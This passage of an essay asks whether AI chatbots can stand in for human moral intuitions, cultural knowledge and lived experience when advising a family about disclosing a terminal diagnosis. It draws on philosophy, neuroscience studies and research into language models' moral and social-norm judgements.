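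The psychologist Joshua Greene supports a similar view with experiments. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025), Greene links utilitarian judgements in humans to cooler, more deliberate thinking. He links deontological judgements, which put duties or rights above the total good, to emotion and context. Greene also reports that people object less when a switch drops the man through a trapdoor than when someone pushes him. He thinks it can't matter morally whether the killer uses his own muscles.

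Frances Kamm replied in 2009, as Pfeffer and colleagues note, that activity in the more emotional areas of the brain does not make a judgement worse. Selim Berker made a more damaging reply the same year. Greene's argument depends on the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant, and no brain scan shows that. People believe it because it seems true when they think about cases, so Greene is using one intuition to reject another. He and Singer are testing intuitions against each other, as Rawls recommended. They may be right about the footbridge case, but they haven't shown that intuitions in general are worthless.

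Sharon Street's 2006 argument covers far more, because natural selection has influenced nearly everything people value, from love of their own children to anger at cheats. Moral realism is the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. If it is correct, and selection had no connection with those truths, it would be an astonishing coincidence for our judgements to come anywhere near them. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who detected moral truths, but the simpler biological explanation is that people with these attitudes left more surviving children.

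David Enoch and other realists answer that natural selection could have pushed people towards moral truths even if nobody detected those truths. If survival is usually good, then creatures that evolved to value it will be right about that much. Critics object that this defence of moral knowledge assumes a moral truth. Realists reply that any defence of eyesight also relies on eyesight at some point. The dispute is still open.

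None of this favours the chatbot over the nurse, however. A language model learns about morality largely from human writing, so an argument that discredits human intuitions also discredits most of the model's training material on the subject. Someone who accepts Singer's narrower argument could try to train a model to ignore muscular force, but would have to use human judgement to decide what else it should ignore.

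### Realism and response-dependence

Street herself concluded that we should give up moral realism and keep our moral judgements. On her view, an intuition is evidence of what we value rather than of moral facts independent of us, which changes the case for human advisers.

For a moral realist, a person's moral intuition is a fallible way of detecting moral truths. An AI system might detect the same truths more reliably. If it did, human intuitions would be worth consulting only to the extent that their mistakes differed from the system's. The nurse could still pass the different-errors test on this view, but being human would not be enough reason to consult her.

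Response-dependence is the view that something is right or wrong because of how suitably placed people would respond to it. By comparison, if well-informed people with a sense of humour would never laugh at a joke, a computer can't discover that it was funny all along. Likewise, if every suitably placed person would be appalled by the relatives' secret, then on this view the secret is wrong, and no amount of intelligence could show otherwise. Human responses help to make the secret wrong, rather than detecting some independent fact.

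This is a weaker guarantee of a role for humans than it seems. "Suitably placed" usually means something like informed, calm and impartial, and a nurse at the end of a double shift may be none of these. In that case, her reaction is only a clue to how suitably placed people would respond. An AI system might also predict those responses without asking anyone.

Much also depends on whose responses count. Firth's ideal observer theory, one form of response-dependence, leaves out much of what the nurse brings because his observer has no emotions. Ben-Moshe's version, built on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, keeps more of it. On Street's view, what someone has reason to do depends on that person's own values. The relatives' intuitions would then matter in deciding what they should do, and the chaplain's would matter mainly by helping the relatives notice their own.

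Someone who can't choose between realism and response-dependence still has reason to consult human intuitions, because they are evidence on both views. If realism is true and Street's coincidence argument is right, however, no adviser has much evidence to rely on. Even if that argument is wrong, realism doesn't guarantee that human intuitions will remain the best evidence available.

### Whether moral judgement needs emotion

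If critics of the ideal observer are right about emotions, an AI system without emotions could know all the facts about the father and still misjudge his case. Studies of people with impaired emotions offer some evidence on this, but it doesn't clearly support either side.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain needed for normal social emotions. The patients had largely intact intelligence and knew the usual moral rules, but showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. The comparison groups were twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Everyone read fifty scenarios and answered yes or no to questions like "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had nothing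 to do with morality, eleven involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a trolley, and twenty-one involved personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge.

The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the patients' odds of saying yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 2.81 times those of the healthy group and 3.30 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The difference came entirely from thirteen hard scenarios, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, where the patients' odds were 4.70 and 5.38 times those of the same two groups, respectively. In the eight easy scenarios, such as abandoning a baby because caring for it is a burden, every patient and nearly everyone else refused.

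Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit rules. In the easy cases, the rule against harming people was enough. In the hard cases, it conflicted with a rule about saving more lives, and the patients lacked the emotional reaction that makes other people hold back. If emotions were only a result of moral judgements, the patients should have answered normally in all the cases. But the study had only six patients, and two of the comparisons with healthy people only just reached statistical significance.

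By contrast, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, found that psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy men did not differ significantly in their answers to moral dilemmas (P = 0.81). The study used twenty-one dilemmas from the same set and tested 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. The psychopaths had little emotional reaction by clinical assessment, and their stress hormones did not rise significantly in a stress test. Yet all three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones.

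Cima and colleagues conclude that emotion is not necessary for judging such dilemmas, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 psychopaths. In four of the eleven personal dilemmas where harming one person benefits others, the share of psychopaths willing to do the harm was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than in the other groups. A 20-point gap amounts to only about three of the 14, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Later work has not settled the matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists four studies in which psychopathy made no difference to such decisions and three in which it went with more utilitarian answers. That paper's title also points to a weakness in both experiments, because "Would you do it?" asks what someone would choose, which might be something he thinks is wrong.

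Psychopaths seem able to recognise many ordinary wrongs. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, a test of 109 offenders, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, not judgements about causing distress. A psychopath may have learned the principles by hearing other people use them, so the facsimile problem can arise in humans too.

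Other evidence makes it hard to believe that removing emotion simply turns people into utilitarians. Patients with damage to the same prefrontal region are unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though they get nothing if they refuse. *The role of social cognition in decision making* takes this to rule out a simple explanation based on weakened emotion. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the patients have lost concern for others but not anger on their own behalf. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people did and became more emotionally aroused.

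So emotion probably does influence human judgement in a narrow range of hard cases. This doesn't show that people without the emotion get those cases wrong, because Singer and his critics would disagree about whether to smother the baby. More worryingly, a review of brain-damage studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that patients with the prefrontal damage tend to judge attempted and accidental harm by the outcome and ignore the intention. They may then think that someone who tries and fails to poison a colleague has done little wrong, a judgement few moral theorists would consider insightful.

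Applying these findings to AI systems is risky. The patients' moral judgement developed with something they later lost, whereas a language model never had it and learned to answer in another way. GPT-4o is more reluctant to push the man than most people are, even though it has no prefrontal cortex.

### Whether a system could have intuitions of its own

Language models can produce moral verdicts without writing out reasoning first. Such a verdict might count as an intuition if an intuition is just a judgement that its holder has not inferred. The definition used here also requires the judgement to seem true to someone, and nobody knows whether anything seems true to a language model. This may not matter much to whether the verdict is evidence, since we trust a thermometer because it is reliable, even though it doesn't feel warm.

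The better reason for doubt is that the verdicts are second-hand. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist. She scored possible responses to a case by how far they served or violated the four principles of medical ethics, and marked the response she thought right. The program, which modelled only her intuitions, then looked for a rule that would reproduce her judgements so that it could predict her advice in new cases. Delphi, a later system, learned from a large collection of moral judgements by ordinary people.

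A system that learns from people can do better than they do. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a system that learns from clear photographs of faces, which people have labelled correctly, and can then recognise blurred faces that people can't. Perhaps a system could learn in the same way from clear moral cases and then get hard ones right. Because its answers would be better than people's, it would have more than a model of human intuitions.

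Machine-learning researchers have explained such results with Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. If Singer is correct about the footbridge, each person is more likely to be wrong about it than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. People who share an evolved bias also fail to meet the theorem's condition that voters judge independently.

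Someone can find out who was in a blurred photograph, but Schuster and Kilov point out that moral answers usually can't be checked independently. When a system trained on easy cases gives a surprising answer about the father, nobody can easily tell whether it has learned something that people missed or made a mistake. The claim that a system has "at best" a model of human intuitions is therefore too strong, but it is hard to say what would convince us that a particular system had more than that.

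### Trolley answers and omission bias in language models

Tests on real models suggest that they do not even copy human intuitions reliably. Pfeffer and colleagues put the lever and footbridge cases to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. They asked each model each question 1,000 times, and told it to answer only yes or no and to give the number of deaths.

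| Answer | Lever: GPT-4o | Lever: o1-mini | Footbridge: GPT-4o | Footbridge: o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o never said to push the man, while o1-mini said so in 40 per cent of requests, or about 60 per cent of those it didn't refuse. Pfeffer and colleagues wonder whether models that are better at logic handle utilitarian arithmetic more easily than respect for rights. Two models and two dilemmas are too few to establish that. Each case also had only one wording, which began by telling the model that it knew the dilemma, so the answers may partly reflect discussions of the case in the training data. Still, two models that one company released four months apart gave very different answers to the most discussed cases in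 the field. A user who trusted "ChatGPT" would not have known that its moral advice had changed.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used more realistic dilemmas and several wordings. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting.

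The size of the effect is clearest in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. For example, a model would be much more likely to favour helping others if that meant staying in a worthy job you hate than if it meant taking some new step.

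The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Cheung and colleagues tested this with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, asking about doing something in one version and about not doing it in the other. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

In the final study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a good chatbot showed the biases, while the version trained only to predict text and one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. Dolan quotes Maier as saying that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such problems.

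All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and developers may have reduced the biases since. The results are still quite strong evidence that a model of human intuitions can fail. The models went wrong on familiar kinds of problem when only the wording changed, so they are unlikely to be dependable on problems that nobody has written about.

### When a difference from human answers is an error

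Some of these failures are errors no matter what is true about morality. Suppose the relatives ask the chatbot "Should we tell him?" and it says no, then the next evening they ask "Should we keep it from him?" and it says no again. One of those answers must be wrong, and we can tell that without knowing how humans would answer.

Omission bias is different because moral theories disagree about whether it is an error. A utilitarian will say that people are wrong to prefer harmful inaction and that the models are more wrong. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will say that some preference for inaction is correct, and will want to know how much. In the father's case, saying nothing is the inaction, so a model with this bias would lean towards keeping the secret. That might change if he asked directly, because keeping the secret would then require lying.

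Human moral judgements aren't always a good standard for AI. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) asked 52 models whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash and compared the answers with those from an earlier survey of people. They scored how strongly each feature of the potential victims affected the choice, with 0 meaning no effect. People favoured the physically fit over the unfit (0.2) and those of high social status over those of low status (0.3). Three Claude models favoured the unfit (about −0.5) and those of low status (about −0.3). Favouring the unfit is odd, but it would also be odd to correct these models to match the human preference for executives over homeless people.

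The numbers may partly reflect models' preferences for certain labels rather than moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to such questions can shift when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", the labels that bin Ahmad and Takemoto used.

A model may also differ from people because it has taken more into account. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a problem that limited minds can only solve approximately. People can consider many of those affected by a decision in a shallow way or a few of them in depth, but they don't have the attention and memory to do both. A system that copied human judgements would also copy the effects of these limits. A system that kept track of every relative, nurse and future patient affected by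 a hospital's rule on secrecy might reach an unfamiliar answer for good reasons. But this is a theoretical possibility, and the paper does not show that present systems differ from people in this way.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human shortcuts often work well, so removing biases from a model requires someone to make an ethical choice about which ones it should keep. Agreement between people and models doesn't prove that both are right. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and language models share a tendency to blame driverless cars. The models could have learned this tendency from people.

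Reflective equilibrium suggests a way to handle a disagreement between the nurse and the chatbot without automatically favouring either. Somebody should reword the question to see whether the chatbot changes its answer, and the nurse should imagine the family with a different accent to see whether she changes hers. If neither answer changes, the relatives can ask what each is responding to and whether, on reflection, it matters to them. Even if the nurse is wrong, her intuition is useful provided it makes the family reconsider something the chatbot overlooked.

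## Knowledge of social meaning and context

A chatbot that can list every principle at stake may still misjudge what the relatives' silence would mean to the father. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained this sort of meaning in 1973 with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each quickly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to let a friend in on a secret. A third boy then winks clumsily to make fun of the second. A camera would record much the same movement each time. To understand what each boy is doing, an observer has to know that people in this group wink as a secret signal and tease each other for doing it badly.

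Whether an act is wrong can depend on its social meaning. Suppose a patient's son hands the doctor an envelope of cash. It may be a gift if he does this after the treatment, in a hospital where grateful families often do the same. It is probably a bribe if he does it the day before the doctor chooses who gets the last private room, even if he has written "thank you" on the envelope. An adviser who knows only that the doctor took an envelope can't tell whether anyone did wrong.

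A social norm is a shared expectation about how appropriate an act is in a setting. Someone can know the norm without knowing what the act means to the people involved. A visitor could learn from a notice that families shouldn't give doctors cash, yet not know whether the staff would take an envelope of cash as an insult, a bribe or a clumsy kindness. Knowing private facts, such as a father's old grievance about his mother's illness, is also different from knowing social meaning. A stranger who learned of the grievance would still need some idea of what silence about illness usually expresses among people like the father.

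Geertz thought that social meanings are public. A wink works only because other people can recognise it, and anthropologists learn to recognise what strangers mean. This counts against the claim that only insiders can understand a community. Language models have learned from a great deal of anthropology, as well as from novels, advice columns and family arguments on the internet, so it is worth testing how much they have learned about social meaning.

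### Attitudes to telling the patient

People's views of a plan like the relatives' vary widely even within one city. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer. Among African Americans 88 per cent said yes, as did 87 per cent of European Americans, but only 65 per cent of Mexican Americans and 47 per cent of Korean Americans did. At least 90 per cent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family.

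An adviser who knew these figures would realise that relatives who want to keep a diagnosis secret may be following an ordinary custom. The figures would help much less with a particular patient. The Korean Americans were split almost evenly, so guessing a Korean American father's wishes from his ethnicity would be little better than chance. Their views also differed by age, with only 25 per cent of those aged 81 or over in favour of telling the patient, compared with 52 per cent of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83 per cent of those who used more English and spent more time with English speakers favoured telling the patient, compared with 60 per cent of the rest.

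The survey is thirty years old and did not use a random sample, so the percentages may be quite different now. Blackhall and colleagues advised doctors to ask each patient, rather than predict from the percentages, whether he wants to hear about his illness and make the decisions or would prefer his family to handle it. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* also recommends asking every patient, regardless of culture. The father could answer that question without learning his diagnosis, though he might guess why the doctor was asking.

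A yes-or-no survey can also record a norm without showing what it means. The interviewers asked whether the *doctor* should tell the patient, and someone who said no might still want to hear the diagnosis from his daughter at home. Santa Clara University's *Minority Patients Need Culture Brokers* describes research in which over 75 per cent of participants wanted the doctor to discuss their diagnosis with a relative instead of with them, and clearly preferred to hear bad news from family. For patients like these, the relatives may really be asking which of them should tell the father.

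Interviews can recover some of this context. In the survey behind *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics*, Korean Americans disliked life-sustaining technology for themselves but favoured it in general. The researchers interviewed a typical respondent, aged 79, to understand these seemingly inconsistent views. Older Korean Americans expected families to shield a dying member from the diagnosis and do everything to keep that person alive. Someone with these expectations could refuse the technology for herself and still think a son failed his father by refusing it for him.

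Meanings also change, sometimes quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys of American doctors in which 90 per cent did not tell patients they had cancer in 1961, but 97 per cent had a policy of telling them by 1979. Withholding a diagnosis, which could have seemed kind in 1961, could have seemed deceitful by then.

### Predicting what most people find appropriate

Language models are very good at predicting average norms, at least in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times to estimate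 the average American rating for each scenario, and compared how far each model and each participant was from the true average.

GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025 that OpenAI has since retired, came closer than all 555 participants, with an average error of 0.68 of a point. Participants could give only whole numbers, so Strimling and colleagues also rounded the models' estimates to make the comparison fairer. After rounding, GPT-4.5 beat 553 participants. Three other models from 2025 did nearly as well: Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 per cent.

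The table shows how far each model was above or below the participants' average on some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

| Scenario | Participants' average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
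| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but the participants' average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated it as private reading during the service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. If so, the mistake was about social meaning, because people who read hymns and scripture are taking part in the service rather than ignoring it. Similarly, mumbling may be the most considerate way to speak to a friend in a cinema, although it sounds rude. These explanations are partly guesswork, since the participants gave only ratings.

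The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Relatives who check one chatbot's advice against another's may therefore get the same mistake from both.

The comparison with people was not quite fair, because the models had to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose five people rate how appropriate it is to cry on a bus as 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and all of them know that the average is 5. Their ratings miss it by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points. A model that predicts 5 beats four of them and ties with the other, although its estimate of the norm is no better than theirs. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and reply that people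 who rate how appropriate something is are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. This is partly true, but someone who dislikes public crying may well rate it lower than she thinks most people would.

A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, dealt with much of this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models clearly outperformed the average participant, who often gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong. The models' advantage therefore didn't come only from having an easier task.

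The follow-up also found that combining human and model estimates worked much better than using either alone, because people and models made different errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that every model rates a scenario 1 point too low. The average of six models is then also 1 point too low. If people are typically wrong by 2 points but in random directions, the average of 25 people is typically wrong by only 0.4 of a point (2 divided by the square root of 25). Human judgement passes the different-errors test here, but mainly when many people's estimates are averaged. The chaplain is one person, and her estimate could make the combined answer worse if the relatives gave it too much weight.

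### Norms in other societies

Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies with estimates from GPT-5 and three models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33.

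Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary things like talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about behaviour that some find vulgar, though they call this interpretation provisional because the study covered only fifteen behaviours. If they are right, a model is least likely to learn the norms that people find too obvious to write about.

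Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference found in survey data between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society. Relatives who don't say where they come from may therefore get advice based on a model's estimates of American family norms.

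About 70 per cent of the survey's participants were students and its samples weren't nationally representative, but the finding fits with other work. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Models do better on some subjects. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, report that models accurately predicted people's beliefs around the world about this topic, which pollsters and journalists cover constantly.

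A chaplain in Los Angeles would probably do worse than these models if asked about all 90 societies. But for her work she only needs to understand the few communities whose families she meets each week. She might well do better than the models on those, though none of these studies tested this.

### Loyalty and close relationships

Even a perfect estimate of an average norm is only a starting point for understanding one family or workplace. A new employee may know that people generally approve of correcting a colleague's mistake, but not that in this office, since last year's redundancies, copying the manager into a correction means "I want your job". Anyone who worked there through the redundancies could tell him.

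Relationships also affect what an act expresses. Reporting a crime to the police is public-spirited, but it may also be a betrayal if the culprit is your brother. In the experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone sees a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit a crime, and the crimes range from minor to very serious. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

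The models nearly always rated reporting as right, but they predicted that people would do it only about half the time. The closer the relationship, the less reporting they predicted and the more they mentioned loyalty. For example, when a best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini rated reporting him as right but predicted that people would not do it. When asked what they would do themselves, the models chose to report more than nine times in ten on average.

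The paper presents this as a failure to apply the social sensitivity that the models have, but it may not be a failure. Predicting what people do ("Do people report it?") is different from judging what they should do ("Is it right?"). The chaplain might also expect most mothers to protect a son who had robbed someone, and still urge this mother to go to the police. It would be more worrying if the models did not count loyalty as a reason at all, but that is hard to tell from a yes or no and a brief explanation. The only human comparison was a pilot in which four people judged 80 of the cases, so the experiment can't show that most people would choose differently from the models.

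These crimes also had victims, and loyalty to a burglar is a fairly weak excuse for ignoring them. The diagnosis case is harder because the relatives owe the same man both loyalty and honesty.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared people and models more directly, using dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed one feature of each dilemma at a time. In a survey of 132 people on twenty dilemmas, the share who would break the rule rose by 12.2 percentage points when the person at risk was a close relation, by 10.5 when the dilemma described suffering vividly, and by 8.3 when it spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule. For most of the 22 models, spelling out the consequences produced the largest shift.

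The human survey was small, so the order of those three figures could easily change in a larger one. A more useful finding is that when the details of the dilemmas changed, the judgements of models that had agreed with people about the originals did not reliably shift as people's did. A chatbot could therefore give the relatives sensible advice about patients in general but give too little weight to a detail their friends would think decisive, such as a promise the father's wife made to him years ago.

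Sauter and Schirmer could also make one small model more or less sensitive to such details by adjusting its internal activity. Engineers may therefore be able to choose how much weight a system gives to family ties, but they would still have to decide how much is right, and more data about what people do can't settle that.

### Whether relatives know the patient better

The simplest reason to ask insiders is that they know the person. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) tested this idea by reviewing sixteen studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and the people who would decide for them, usually close relatives, tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no better when the patient had chosen the decision-maker, or when the two had already discussed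 the patient's wishes.

Relatives do better than random guessing between yes and no, which would be right half the time, but they are still wrong in about a third of cases. One likely reason is that they assume the patient wants what they would want. The studies asked about treatment, not about hearing a diagnosis, so the father's wife may do better or worse than 68 per cent. Still, forty years of marriage shouldn't make her certain that she knows what he wants.

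Relatives can also describe a custom correctly but be wrong about what the patient wants. CancerNetwork, a website for cancer specialists, describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish woman with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asked her doctors not to tell her how serious her illness was, and explained that in their culture her husband and his rabbi would decide what she should know. When her family was out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know. The junior doctor may have known very little about her community, but had heard from her directly what she wanted.

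Because relatives can misjudge what an incapacitated patient would want, some researchers have proposed AI preference predictors. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested basing the prediction on the choices of people who resemble the patient. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained further on material about the individual patient, such as his own writing and past medical decisions.

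The evidence for such systems is still indirect. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A system can achieve this just by knowing what most people want. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a system that always picks it will match 70 per cent of people, while two people picked at random will match only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Knowing what most people want may not be enough to predict a man's choice better than his wife can.

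A personal predictor also has to be trained on a record of the person, and a man who rarely writes anything down leaves little to train on. In any case, Rid and Wendler designed their predictor for patients who can't speak for themselves. The father can still speak, so someone should ask him how much he wants to know before his wife or a machine tries to predict it.

### Which gaps more context would close

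Much of what insiders know, like the sister's memory of that grievance, stops being an advantage once someone types it into the system. A well-designed system would ask for such details, including who usually gives bad news in the family. It would probably learn more from how the father took his last piece of bad news than from his ethnic group, since the Korean Americans in Blackhall's study were so evenly divided. Developers can also narrow this gap by letting a system remember earlier conversations or, with permission, read the family's messages.

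Some local knowledge is harder to pass on because the people who have it don't think of it as information. Suppose the father sends his wife to fetch tea whenever he wants to talk seriously with someone. His brother has seen him do this for forty years, so when it happens on the ward, the brother sits down and waits. He might never mention the habit to a chatbot, because he has never put it into words. For now, he passes the information test. A device that recorded the family for long enough might also detect the pattern, as Geertz's view of meaning would lead us to expect, but many families would refuse to have one in the room.

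The brother and the chatbot may both know little about what a new practice means to people. Some hospitals, for example, now send test results straight to patients' phones. If the daughter quietly takes her father's phone away, it may be unclear whether she is protecting him, much as she would by asking the doctor to wait, or stealing from him. People haven't had long to develop a shared understanding of this, so a model has little text to learn from and the chaplain has seen few cases. Family members have an advantage over any outside adviser because they can tell each other how they would take it, and what they say helps to settle what taking the phone means among them.

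People within a culture can also disagree about what an act means. Suppose half of the family would rate keeping the secret 9 out of 9 for appropriateness, and the other half would rate it 1. The average would be 5, a rating nobody gave. The grandmother finds silence tender and the granddaughter finds it insulting, and both are insiders. If either told a doctor what "our culture" requires, she would be taking a side in a family argument.

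Santa Clara University argues for culture brokers, people who can help doctors and a patient's community understand each other. Someone like that could do the same for the grandmother and the granddaughter. A chatbot could probably do this quite well if it had both their accounts, but it usually has only the account of the relative who is typing. The chaplain can go and find the granddaughter, and can also sit with the father and ask how much he wants to know.

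## Lived experience

If the father asks the chaplain what it is like to be dying, she can only pass on what other patients have told her, but the aunt who spent months pretending to her own dying husband can talk about pretending from experience.

The phrase "lived experience" covers four things, and the aunt has some of each. She knows what it is like to lie every evening to someone she loves. Months of nursing gave her the practical skill of telling when he was tired and when he was avoiding a question. Her social position, as an unpaid carer whom the doctors barely noticed, let her see how rarely they asked him anything directly. She also remembers particular events, such as the night he asked whether it was worth renewing his passport.

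The argument that an AI system needs people like her has four steps:

1. Some moral questions turn on how a situation feels or looks from the inside.
2. A person can know that only by going through the situation.
3. An AI system has not gone through it.
4. So on these questions the system needs someone who has.

Step 1 seems true of the diagnosis case, because whether keeping the secret is kind depends partly on how the father would feel if he half guessed it. Steps 2 and 3 are harder to defend.

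### Mary and the ability reply

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* recounts, she has learned all the physical information there is about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts, is false. Step 2 relies only on the weaker conclusion that no amount of study could have taught Mary this. A chatbot that has learned about grief from text seems to be in much the same position.

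The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied that people in Mary's position gain abilities, not information. They become able to recognise the experience, imagine it, and predict their own behaviour by imagining it. Someone who has tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream, an ability that lessons can't teach. Lewis compares us to a machine made of two devices. One stores what people tell it and reasons about it, and the other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to so that it can recognise the pattern again. We have no reason to expect this machine to make a template from a description alone. When it has the description without the template, Lewis writes, "it lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information".

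If Lewis is right, the aunt may not know any fact about what secrecy feels like that a chatbot couldn't have read. But she can use her abilities to answer new questions. If the relatives wonder whether to tell a ten-year-old grandson the secret, she can imagine herself back in her own kitchen with a child who knows, and tell them she couldn't have borne it. The chatbot has to infer an answer from what people have written, though its answer may be good.

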